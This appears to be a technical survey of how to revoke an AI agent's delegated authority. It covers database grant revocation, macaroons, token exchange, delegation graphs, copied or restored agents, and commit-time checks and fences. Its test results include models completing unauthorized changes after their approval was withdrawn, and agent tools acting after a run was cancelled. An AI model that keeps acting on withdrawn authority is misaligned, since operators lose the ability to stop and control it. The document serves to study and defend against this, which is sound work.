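Database designers took another route and had the system record who had granted what to whom. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes this approach in System R, an IBM database. Whoever created a table had every right over it and could grant some of those rights to others, with or without permission to grant them further.

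In Griffiths and Wade's definition, revoking a grant must leave everything as if the grant had never been made. Under this rule, called *recursive revocation*, if A granted a right to X and X granted it to Y, revoking X's right also revokes Y's, because X would have had no right to pass on.

If X also holds the right from someone else, leaving X's grants in place fails when grants run in a circle. Suppose A grants a right to X, X grants it to Y, and Y grants it back to X. When A revokes X's right, X still has a grant from Y, and Y has one from X, so both would keep access without any remaining grant from A.

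Griffiths and Wade solved this with timestamps. After a revocation, the database finds the earliest remaining grant of that right to X. It then revokes every grant of the right that X made before that time, and repeats the process for each recipient. In the circle, X's only remaining grant came from Y, after X had granted the right to Y. The database therefore revokes Y's right, and then X's.

The rule can separate an agent from its helper in ways that look odd at first. The grants below follow one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, with the names changed:

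| Time | Grant on the order table |
|---|---|
| 15 | Manager A gives the agent the rights to read and insert |
| 20 | Manager B gives the agent the rights to read and delete |
| 25 | The agent gives its helper the rights to read, insert and delete |
| 30 | Manager C gives the agent the rights to read and delete |

At time 35, manager B revokes its grant. The agent can still delete because manager C also granted it that right. The helper can't, because without B's grant the agent would have had no right to delete when it passed that right on at time 25. The helper can still read and insert because A's grant at time 15 supports both rights.

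Griffiths and Wade saw a weakness in this. If A and B both gave the agent the same right before the agent passed it on, the helper keeps the right after A revokes it, even if A had granted it for the helper's use. A also can't predict whether the helper will lose the right, because A can't see what others have granted. Their remedy is an optional label. If the agent passes on A's right under A's label, revoking the labelled grant removes the helper's right, whatever else the agent holds.

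System R computed a user's rights to a table only once in each transaction, so a revocation took effect after the current transaction ended.

### Three choices in every revocation

Revoking everything downstream is not always right. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, contrast an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their rights. The permissions that the first employee gave to colleagues should probably stand, but those given by the second should be revoked.

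Cramer and Casini build on a 2001 classification by Hagström and colleagues that breaks a revocation into three choices. The examples apply this classification to the purchasing agent.

| Dimension | The choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A *local* revocation affects only the recipient. A *global* one also affects everyone who got the right from it. | The manager revokes the agent's payment right. A local revocation leaves the helpers buying, and a global one stops them. |
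| Dominance | A *weak* revocation leaves other people's grants to the same recipient in place. A *strong* one overrides those that depend on the revoker. | The manager's deputy had also given the agent a payment right. A weak revocation leaves the deputy's grant, and a strong one removes it. |
| Resilience | A *delete* removes the grant, and anyone with the power to do so can grant it again. A *negative* adds a ban that overrides new grants until someone lifts it. | At 9:09 the deputy, unaware of the problem, grants the right again. After a delete the agent can buy, and after a negative it can't. |

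The three choices give eight combinations. The strong, global and negative options are the natural ones for an agent that may be under an attacker's control. A weak, local delete suits a planned handover. The original System R design offered only a recursive revoke, and *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added one that doesn't cascade.

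Cramer and Casini found cases in which the classification's definitions give inconsistent results. Suppose the manager has authorized both the purchasing agent and one helper directly. The agent tries to grant the helper the same right again at about the same time as the manager performs a strong, global delete on the agent. The helper keeps its direct grant if the manager's command arrives first, but loses everything, including the right it got from the manager, if the agent's grant arrives first. When software issues both commands, the outcome can depend on a difference of a few milliseconds.

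Cramer and Casini give another example, in which someone with the power to perform strong revocations deletes a user's right, and the owner later decides that this person should never have had that power. Taking the power away doesn't restore the deleted right. They therefore implement strong revocations as bans, which stop counting when the revoker loses its power. If faulty monitoring software had automatically banned 100 healthy agents, an operator could then restore them all by withdrawing the software's authority, without granting each right again.

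### Macaroons: easy to narrow, hard to recall

System R could trace every grant because one database recorded them all. Agents often pass authority on without telling any central system. *Macaroons*, a token design that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, let a holder do this safely by adding conditions to a token. They rely on a *keyed hash*, a function HMAC(key, text) that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The purchasing agent could narrow its payment token for a helper as follows:

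1. The payment server keeps a secret key K. It computes S₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) and gives the agent the identifier and S₀.
2. The agent adds the condition "supplier 17 only" and computes S₁ = HMAC(S₀, "supplier 17 only").
3. It adds "at most $50" and computes S₂ = HMAC(S₁, "at most $50").
4. It gives the helper the identifier, the two conditions and S₂, but not S₀ or S₁.
5. When the helper pays, the payment server repeats the whole calculation from K. It accepts the payment if it arrives at S₂ and both conditions hold.

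The helper can add further conditions but can't remove existing ones, because that would require an earlier code it never received. The agent did all this without contacting the server.

That convenience also makes macaroons hard to recall, because no server knows that the helper's token exists until the helper uses it. The payment server can quickly stop the agent and everything derived from its token by rejecting the identifier, but each server that accepts the token has to learn of the decision. To stop only one helper, the server would need a condition in that token naming the helper, and only the agent could have added it.

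*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) lists macaroons among the designs that depend on narrowing, checking back with a server, or short lifetimes. The agent or the issuer has to add those limits in advance. If each helper's macaroon expires after five minutes, each helper can still spend up to $500 after the order, and the agent has to keep supplying new macaroons. A condition that an outside service must confirm shortens the delay but requires the extra query that the macaroon was supposed to avoid.

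### Token exchange: descendants that outlive their parent

Under OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the agent sends its own token to the authorization server and receives a new one for a helper, possibly with a narrower scope. The server issues every descendant token, so it can track them all.

Identifying the credentials derived from a token does not revoke them. Token exchange under RFC 8693 is a single event that creates no lasting link between the original token and the new one, so each deployment decides whether revoking the first also revokes the second. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out more generally in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revoking the first credential closes only one route to access, because that credential may already have been used to obtain another.

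Suppose the purchasing agent's token runs from 9:00 to 10:00. At 9:05 the agent exchanges it for two new tokens for its helpers, each valid for an hour. The manager revokes the agent's token at 9:08, and the payment server uses introspection, so the agent stops at once. The helpers' tokens stay active until 10:05, and in those 57 minutes the helpers spend $11,400. If the authorization server never lets a new token outlast the old one, the helpers stop at 10:00 and spend $10,400. If the helpers can exchange their tokens again and the authorization server doesn't check the original grant, the spending has no fixed end.

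Even banning the purchasing agent may not stop the helpers it has passed authority to. An exchanged token can record a chain of actors, with the current one first. Under RFC 8693, servers are to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. A payment server that rejects the purchasing agent would still accept a token whose current actor is a helper.

An authorization server can close these gaps by recording each token's parent, reporting a token as inactive if any ancestor has lost its authority, and refusing further exchanges. This takes effect immediately for servers that use introspection. Servers that check self-contained tokens locally still need short token lifetimes or revocation notices.

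### When two operators authorize the same agent

Both the rule that every descendant stops with its parent and Deochake's heartbeat credentials assume that each agent has one parent. But companies often run one specialist agent that serves several others. If one of those agents loses its authority, the specialist may still have good reason to continue working for the others.

Liu, Yu and Jiang's VERA, from August 2026, defines exactly who should lose authority in such cases. It treats delegations as a graph G, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow, or *edge*, from giver to recipient. The starting points, or *roots*, are parties that everyone has agreed to trust, such as the operators. Reach(G) is the set of everyone that can be reached from a root by following the arrows. Withdrawing the delegation e should cut

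T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "minus". In words, the agents to cut are those that had a path from a root before the withdrawal and have none after it. Put another way, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it used e. A program can work this out by walking through the graph twice, once with e and once without.

Suppose operator A authorizes a planner, the planner authorizes a worker, and operator B separately authorizes the same worker. A *tree cascade* cuts the recipient of a withdrawn delegation and everything below it, so if A withdraws its delegation, both the planner and the worker are cut, even though B still authorizes the worker.

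| Withdrawn | Still reachable | VERA cuts | A tree cascade cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → planner | A, B, worker | Planner | Planner and worker |
| planner → worker | A, B, planner, worker | Nobody | Worker |
| B → worker | A, B, planner, worker | Nobody | Worker |
| A → planner and B → worker | A, B | Planner and worker | Planner and worker |

When A withdraws its grant, the planner stops but the worker continues for B. A tree cascade would have interrupted B's work because of a decision unrelated to B.

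The last row, where both edges are withdrawn together, is easy to get wrong. Withdrawing A → planner alone cuts off only the planner, and withdrawing B → worker alone cuts off nobody. A system that works out each answer from the original graph and then combines them would cut off only the planner, leaving the worker running with no authority. The system has to remove both edges before calculating, or update the graph after each removal. Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 39,991 sets of simultaneous withdrawals in random graphs, and it left at least one agent running without authority in about 21% of them. The problem is most likely in an emergency, when several people revoke at once.

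A cascade can also revoke too little. Suppose the worker runs on systems at B's company, but B never authorized it, and its only authority came through the planner. A revocation that covers only A's own systems would stop the planner but miss the worker. Under VERA's formula, both would lose access.

The formula needs a separate graph for each permission. If the planner passed on the right to spend from A's account, and B granted only the right to write to B's database, the payment graph has no edge from B. Withdrawing A's grant then ends the worker's right to pay but not its right to write to B's database. Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents adds that the worker must explicitly switch to B's authority before it continues. Otherwise, its legitimate activity could hide continued use of A's authority. Payments the worker had already begun for A are a separate problem.

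### Proving who should be cut

B's company has no reason to take A's word about which agents have lost their authority. Liu and colleagues therefore make the result something that any server can check, without asking a central service. Each giver's organization signs its delegations, and each recipient's organization signs a complete list of the delegations that the recipient has accepted. When someone revokes a delegation, a server receives a list of agents to cut and a list of survivors, with supporting evidence, and checks four things:

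1. The signatures on the delegations and revocations are valid.
2. Each survivor has at least one unbroken path from a root. For the worker, that is B → worker.
3. For each agent to be cut, the evidence includes every delegation that it accepted, and each one either has been revoked or comes from another agent on the cut list.
4. Every agent on a signed roster is on exactly one of the two lists.

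The signed list of accepted delegations prevents A's company from making the worker look as if it has lost its authority by hiding B's delegation to it. The software rejected all 40 attempts to do this.

With 2,000 agents, checking the evidence took a median of 464 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on signatures. A server does this check when a revocation arrives, not on each call. The evidence was about 69% as large as the full graph, so sending only the evidence saves a modest amount of data.

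### The 320 preserved agents

For the main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They selected 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent still had another parent. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases, while a tree cascade cut it every time.

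That result is less impressive than it looks, because the formula by definition keeps an agent that has another valid path, and a tree cascade by definition cuts that agent off. The runs show that the software turns LangGraph's records into correct graphs and applies the rule without mistakes. Each combination ran 20 times with the same outcome, so the 320 cases amount to about 16 different ones.

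A broader comparison covered 1,960 withdrawals, including those that should cut someone off. A tree cascade gave exactly the right answer in 35.7% of them. A revocation limited to one organization was right in 49.0%, but it missed all 880 cases that crossed an organizational boundary. VERA and recomputing authority from the complete graph were both right every time, but VERA doesn't require a server to hold the whole graph.

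Liu and colleagues used their own workflows, which can't show how often companies share agents in this way. A scan of 28 LangGraph applications written by other developers gives some indication. Of the 47 graphs it produced, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one parent. But those graphs describe the planned flow of work in the code, not actual grants of authority.

The tests also don't cover the delivery of revocation notices. VERA determines who should lose access once a server receives a notice, but not when the notice arrives. It also doesn't protect against an organization that signs contradictory records.

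Under VERA, any one valid path is enough to spare a shared agent, which can be a mistake when policy requires more than one approval. If both operators must approve payments over $500, the worker should lose the right to make them when A withdraws approval, even though B still approves. Zhu and Wang handle this by listing the combinations of roots that suffice, which here are {A} or {B} for ordinary payments and {A, B} for large ones.

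The right response also depends on why A withdrew the planner's authority. If the planner's project has ended, the worker should carry on for B. But if an attacker has taken over the planner, it may already have sent the worker hostile instructions, and B needs a warning. Liu and colleagues accept that cutting off a whole agent or organization is the right response to a stolen key. VERA is the wrong tool for that case, just as a local revocation is wrong for an employee who has abused their rights.

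### Copied, restarted and restored agents

An agent's authority can also multiply without deliberate delegation, when somebody copies, restarts or restores the agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) covers agents that rewrite their own code and produce successors. Many of the same problems arise with an ordinary agent that runs from a saved state.

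Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of $2,000 and has spent $1,000 by 9:05, when the operator makes two copies and shuts down the original. Each copy starts with a record showing $1,000 left, so the total can reach $3,000, just as gateways with the same stale balance can overspend a shared budget. Zhu and Wang's rule is that copying *divides* authority. A central ledger keeps the following true at all times:

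money already spent + what every active copy may still spend ≤ the original grant.

The ledger could give each copy $500, since $1,000 + $500 + $500 = $2,000. It retires the original and activates the copies in a single step.

Copies can also combine rights other than budgets. If one copy can read suppliers' bank details and another can send email outside the company, together they could leak the details, though neither could alone. Zhu and Wang's model therefore checks each action as a whole, including the data's source and destination, against the rights of one agent. Their prototype is simpler and never lets two active copies hold the same right. The two helpers both write to the order database, so this rule would hinder them unless the operator split that right by supplier.

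Restarting an agent is risky when the old copy is still running. If monitoring software mistakes a slow agent for a crashed one and starts a replacement, both can buy parts, at $400 a minute. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ledger activates the replacement and shuts out the original in one step. To test this, they killed the program at 16 points during a handover. The system recovered with only the old agent authorized in 12 cases and only the new one in the other four.

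Restoring an agent from a backup can undo a revocation and reset a budget. Suppose the operator responds to the wrong purchases by restoring the agent as it was at 9:00. The backup contains the tokens the agent held then, and its records show the full $2,000 available. If nothing outside the agent keeps count, the restored agent has no record of the $1,600 it had spent by 9:08. In the October design, a restored agent gets a new identity even if its code is identical, because the identity includes a fresh serial number. Approvals for the old identity don't carry over, and the ledger still shows $400 left.

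The ledger also blocks descendants that are offline when the manager revokes their authority. Each agent's record lists all of its ancestors, and the ledger keeps a permanent list of revoked agents. Before every payment, it checks whether any agent is on both lists. If a grandchild was offline at 9:08 and comes back online at noon, its first purchase fails, even though nobody sent it a message. It can continue only under a new grant from an authority outside the revoked family. Replacing an agent in the normal way doesn't put it on the revoked list, so its successors keep working.

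This design gives each agent exactly one parent, so it can't represent the worker that A and B share. VERA handles shared agents but doesn't track budgets or copies. An operator who needs both shared agents and this tracking can't simply combine this design with VERA.

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases of their own, and it correctly allowed 14 and refused 18. A simplified rule that checks each successor separately against its parent's limits got 29 right. It missed the duplicated budget and two cases in which authority outlived a revoked ancestor or came back after a rollback. These tests show that the prototype follows its own rules, but they don't indicate how common such failures are. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends it requests, as a real system would have to, and it protects only payments that go through its ledger.

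An operator can get part of the benefit with ordinary tools. Keeping credentials out of backups means a restored agent has to ask the authorization server for new ones. Giving each copy its own account lets the manager see how many copies there are.

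## What happens to actions already under way?

Cutting off the purchasing agent, its helpers and its copies stops new orders, but an order that a server has already accepted may still go through. If the manager revokes a permission after the server has checked it but before the money moves, the payment proceeds on the outdated check. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap.

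If the payment server checks the token and pays 50 milliseconds later, a revocation has about one chance in 300 of arriving between the check and the payment. If orders wait in a queue for three minutes after the check, then at any moment 12 orders, worth $600 in total, have been checked but not yet paid.

Such gaps have appeared in shipped products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for the agent programs Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In five, the program still relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. For example, after a user approved running a script in OpenClaw, someone could rewrite the script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the program did something the approval didn't cover, such as transferring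 a file on a different machine from the one the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

### One order, stage by stage

Zhou and Zhang point out that what a revocation can still prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment tool puts each order in a queue. Three minutes later, a worker program takes the order out, reserves $50 from the budget and sends the payment. When the manager revokes the agent's token at 9:08, the agent has placed 32 orders. The worker has paid for 20, and 12 are still in the queue.

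| Stage | What has happened | What revoking the agent's token still prevents | What else could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has asked for the purchase | The whole purchase, if the tool's server knows of the revocation | Nothing else needed |
| Queued | The tool's server has accepted and stored the order | Nothing, unless the worker checks the agent's authority again | Deleting the order from the queue |
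| Reserved | The ledger has set $50 aside | Nothing, unless someone also cancels the reservation | Cancelling the reservation before the worker pays |
| Submitted | The payment service has the request | Only a repeat of the request | The service's own cancellation function, if it has one |
| Unknown | The connection timed out before a reply | Only a repeat of the request | The same function, once a status query shows that the payment is pending |
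| Paid | The supplier has the money | Nothing | Nothing, though the supplier can give a refund |

The worker pays with its own credential, so revoking the agent's token doesn't affect it. If the worker never checks the agent's authority again, it keeps paying until 9:11 and spends another $600. If it checks before each payment, the 12 waiting orders fail, and the total loss is $1,000 instead of the $1,600 that an agent paying immediately, without a queue, would have spent.

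The unknown stage is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. An ordinary program that gets no reply usually resends the request with the same identifier, which many services use to avoid paying twice. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout. It might split the order in two or switch to another supplier, and the new request won't match the old one. This is another reason for the budget ledger to keep the original $50 reserved.

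### Tools that finish after the run has stopped

An action can also be under way inside the agent's own software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small scripted programs and no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Each tool logged its effect at the commit point, after which the tool can't undo the action by itself. Khan cancelled a run or let it pass a deadline, then looked for effects logged after the framework had reported the stop.

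In all six frameworks, Khan found a setup in which a tool still took effect after the run was cancelled. In Python, the usual cause was a tool running on a separate thread, which kept going after the framework stopped waiting for it. Tools that the framework could interrupt stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them. Their JavaScript equivalents kept running, because the language has no way to interrupt such a task from outside.

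Deadlines did not always stop actions in time. Microsoft's framework and both versions of LangGraph let an action take effect after the caller had received a timeout. Khan imposed a deadline from outside on Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph, which have no run deadline of their own. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. LlamaIndex and the OpenAI SDK passed; the SDK does not allow a deadline on a tool it can't interrupt. Khan also found that pausing a run for human approval did not reliably hold back all of its actions.

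A stopped run normally leaves at most one late action. If a payment takes two seconds, a purchasing agent has one in progress about 13% of the time. Cancelling one agent risks one $50 payment, but cancelling 10,000 at once would leave about 1,333 late payments, worth roughly $67,000. A false timeout can cost more per agent, because the agent may treat a successful payment as failed and pay again.

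The scripted programs show that late effects can happen but not how often they do. A LlamaIndex user independently reported a task that ran to completion after its run had ended, which is some confirmation that these effects happen.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. According to Temporal's documentation, a job must cooperate in its own cancellation. A tool that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped. Without progress reports, the same tool acted after the cancellation. The developer of a payment tool can therefore reduce the problem by having the tool check for cancellation immediately before it pays.

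### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, doesn't rely on the tool or the framework to stop. It is a separate program that every effect has to pass through. Before acting, a tool sends the gate the identifier of its run and a fixed name for the effect, such as "pay for order 17". It acts only if the gate replies "release." The gate works through its rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
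2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

When a leftover thread wakes up and tries to make a payment for a cancelled run, the gate blocks the payment. The gate blocked the late effects in all six frameworks. It required a wrapper around the tools, 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript, and no changes to the frameworks. The operator's stop button has to notify the gate as well as the framework.

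Khan measured the gate's overhead by running an agent through 20 simulated customer-service conversations. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. It released all 20 legitimate writes.

A small gap remains between the gate's reply and the action. Suppose a payment thread gets its release at 9:07:59, stalls, and sends the payment at 9:08:01. If the manager cancels at 9:08:00, the money still leaves because the gate has already released the payment. Khan accepts that the gate can't recall anything it has released. The check has to happen inside the action to close this gap.

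### Checking at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro calls this *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes the change checks the authority in the same indivisible step. For a write to the order database, one transaction would lock the approval record, confirm that the approval still holds, write the order and release the lock. A revocation then takes effect either before the transaction, so the write fails, or after it, so the write was authorized when it happened.

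The check covers five things. The examples apply them to one of the agent's payments.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The grant is live | The manager's approval is still in force |
| The facts behind it are current | Nobody has changed the order since the approval |
| Earlier steps are complete | The second signatory has finished reviewing it |
| The grant covers this exact action | The supplier, order and amount all match |
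| The route is still open | The operator hasn't cancelled this run |

All five requirements must hold for the *same* approval. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of an order, someone edits it to version 8, and the manager's deputy approves version 8 and then withdraws that approval. A server that tests each requirement separately finds a live approval (the manager's) and an approval for the current version (the deputy's), so it pays, even though no approval in force covers version 8. In Santos-Grueiro's design, each piece of evidence is tied to a specific approval, so the server rejects this combination. If the manager and deputy had both approved version 8, either approval would be enough even after the other was no longer in force.

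One transaction can't cover both the approval and the payment when they are in different services. The remedy is to reserve authority, rather than money as a budget ledger does. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact payment, and the payment server uses up that permission in the same step as the payment.

The drawback is that a reservation keeps working until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval a moment after the reservation is issued. Santos-Grueiro proves that the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. With a ten-second lifetime and accurate clocks, the purchasing agent could still make one $50 payment for each outstanding reservation within ten seconds of its issue. It couldn't use a reservation twice or spend it on something else.

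Very short lifetimes block legitimate work. When 16 workers shared one client process, a request typically took 342 milliseconds from issue to use, so almost none finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and on one cloud machine 95.5% of requests then finished in time. The whole path took about 50 milliseconds, including less than one for the extra checking.

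Checking the approval again just before the write can't replace a reservation, because the approval can still be withdrawn between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this in a workflow with separate approval and ticket services, withdrawing the approval immediately after the second check. The write went through in all 15 runs. With reservations, the approval service refused to issue the permission, and no write went through. The withdrawals were deliberately timed, so the runs show that the gap exists but don't measure how often a real revocation would fall within it. They also don't test a withdrawal after the reservation is issued, which the expiry time has to handle.

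### Will the agent notice that its authority has gone?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would stop by themselves once a change was no longer authorized. The instructions for each of the 18 tasks allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change.

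| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its runs. A notice almost eliminated unauthorized changes by the three strongest models. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT looked up the status in 34 of its 36 runs, and its failures fell from 25 to 2. Without a signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agent had no way to learn that the approval was no longer in effect.

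Notices are worth sending, but they can't replace a check by the service, because a revocation can come after the agent last looks for notices. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

A refusal at the commit point also needn't end the job. In one set of software tasks, agents had to fix a bug and publish the result, but the experiment silently withdrew their approval to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the state of the files let GPT, Fable and Sonnet publish there in all 12 runs. A service that also checked the approval blocked all 12. In 11 of those, the agent then published to a separate test system for which it still had approval, as its instructions allowed.

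### Closing every path

Commit-time checks protect one service at a time, but the purchasing agent may have authority in several. Even after the cancellation is confirmed, the token revoked and the process stopped, a queued message could still lead to a payment. Zhu and Wang's September paper on long-running agents describes how to establish that withdrawn authority can't cause anything new at any of the services. They call this goal *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original source of the authority, here the manager's grant, and quiescence means that nothing further can happen under it. Work that other people authorized can continue.

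The procedure has five steps:

1. *Retire the epoch.* A central ledger numbers each period of the manager's grant. The shutdown order moves it from epoch 7 to epoch 8, and from then on nobody can issue, renew or delegate rights under epoch 7. PORTICO uses epochs in a similar way to retire a coding agent's old handles. The ledger also fixes the list of services to close and the list of messages already sent between them.
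2. *Find the work that depends on it.* This includes queued orders, scheduled jobs, reservations and helpers' tokens. Work that has another valid source of authority, the case that VERA handles, can switch to it and continue.
3. *Fence each commit point.* Each service records a fence in its own log. After that entry it rejects anything that relies on epoch 7. For each action it accepted earlier that is still open, it issues a signed receipt.
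4. *Account for messages in transit.* Each message has a unique identifier and must end in exactly one way: accepted, rejected by a fence, or expired.
5. *Give a verdict.* The result is *quiescent* if everything is accounted for, *not quiescent* if something is known to be still live, and *indeterminate* if evidence is missing.

Step 4 is needed because the queue and the payment server can both correctly report that they have no pending work while an order is still in transit between them. Matching each message sent with its outcome reveals the missing order.

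In the example of the purchasing agent with the three-minute queue, the manager might retire epoch 7 at 9:08:00, while the payment server doesn't install its fence until 9:08:20. At 9:08:15 the worker pays for one more order, and the payment server issues a receipt. The fence rejects the other 11 orders. Once every service has reported, the verdict is quiescent because the receipt accounts for the $50 spent after the manager retired the epoch. If the payment server never confirms its fence, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the manager waits.

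Retiring the epoch stops new authority from spreading, but only the fences stop work already under way. Step 3 is therefore subject to the same propagation delay as any other revocation notice.

### What the fence changed

Zhu and Wang tested a worker process that had already scheduled an action when the test program sent it a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, then attempted the action anyway.

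| What the test did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Also retired the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Also installed a fence | 2 | Rejected both times |
| Restarted the system after installing the fence | 1 | Rejected |
| Used a process that had loaded its data before the shutdown | 1 | Rejected |

In the first three rows the worker took the same steps in the same order, so the difference in outcome came from the fence. The last two rows are tests of whether a restart or an old copy of the data can restore revoked authority. Neither can, because the system saves the fence and reloads it before each decision.

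These runs were among 17 cases, all of which ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. In other cases the program correctly reported "not quiescent" while a message was in transit and "indeterminate" when a service supplied no evidence. All the actions were records in a local test program, with no payment company or queue provider involved, so the results support the logic but don't show how many real services could supply the receipts. Zhu and Wang also prove that a verdict of quiescent is always correct if the list of services is complete and each fence works as specified.

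### What a fence can't reach

That assumption is hard to meet in practice. As with Okta's gateway, a fence can't stop payments that take another route, for example because a developer forgot to include one tool. Khan tried to make such mistakes harmless by having the operating system block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to pay, which someone will notice. The network block doesn't cover effects that travel through shared files or local connections, so Khan had to add separate restrictions for those. Because the tools can connect only to the gate, a program with outside access has to send the approved payments.

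A provider that reveals too little can't be certified. For example, a supplier might take orders by email and offer no way to look them up or cancel them. It may have finished with the agent's orders, or it may have scheduled a repeat order for tomorrow. If its replies are the same in both cases, no observer can tell them apart. Zhu and Wang use this to prove that no method can always give the right answer about such a provider, so the procedure reports "indeterminate." The operator can put a fence in front of the supplier to block new orders, but that reveals nothing about orders the supplier already has.

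An operator can find out in advance how much a provider can help. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities: cancelling a submitted request, recognizing a duplicate, and reporting whether a request went through. A provider that can only recognize duplicates makes retries safe but can't resolve an unknown outcome. For an agent that spends money, status reports matter most after a revocation, because the manager can use them to see which payments to follow up on.

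### Undoing what got through

Once an action is complete, the operator needs *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. The idea comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps, each with its own compensating step, and called this a *saga*. For a wrong order, the compensating steps might be to ask the supplier to cancel the delivery, request a refund and mark the order as cancelled in the database.

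Compensation needs its own authority because the agent no longer has any. A fence that rejects everything from epoch 7 also rejects the agent's refund requests. Zhu and Wang therefore treat compensation as separate work with separate approval. The company could give a cleanup program the right to request refunds but not to make purchases. In the example with the late fence, that program would need to recover 21 payments totaling $1,050. The payment records cover the 20 made before the shutdown, and the receipt identifies the one made after it.

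Undoing the agent's 48 database writes by restoring the old values can destroy good data if the warehouse has updated the same records since. Adding a correcting entry that leaves the history in place is safer, though someone may still have to work out the right value.

Some actions have no compensation. A supplier that has received another company's bank details by mistake can't unlearn them, and Zhou and Zhang note that a refund does not undo an unauthorized disclosure. Such actions need protection before the commit point, such as a deliberate delay. If the purchasing agent's queue had held each order for eight minutes instead of three, and the worker had checked the agent's authority before paying, the manager's instruction at 9:08 would have stopped all 32 payments.
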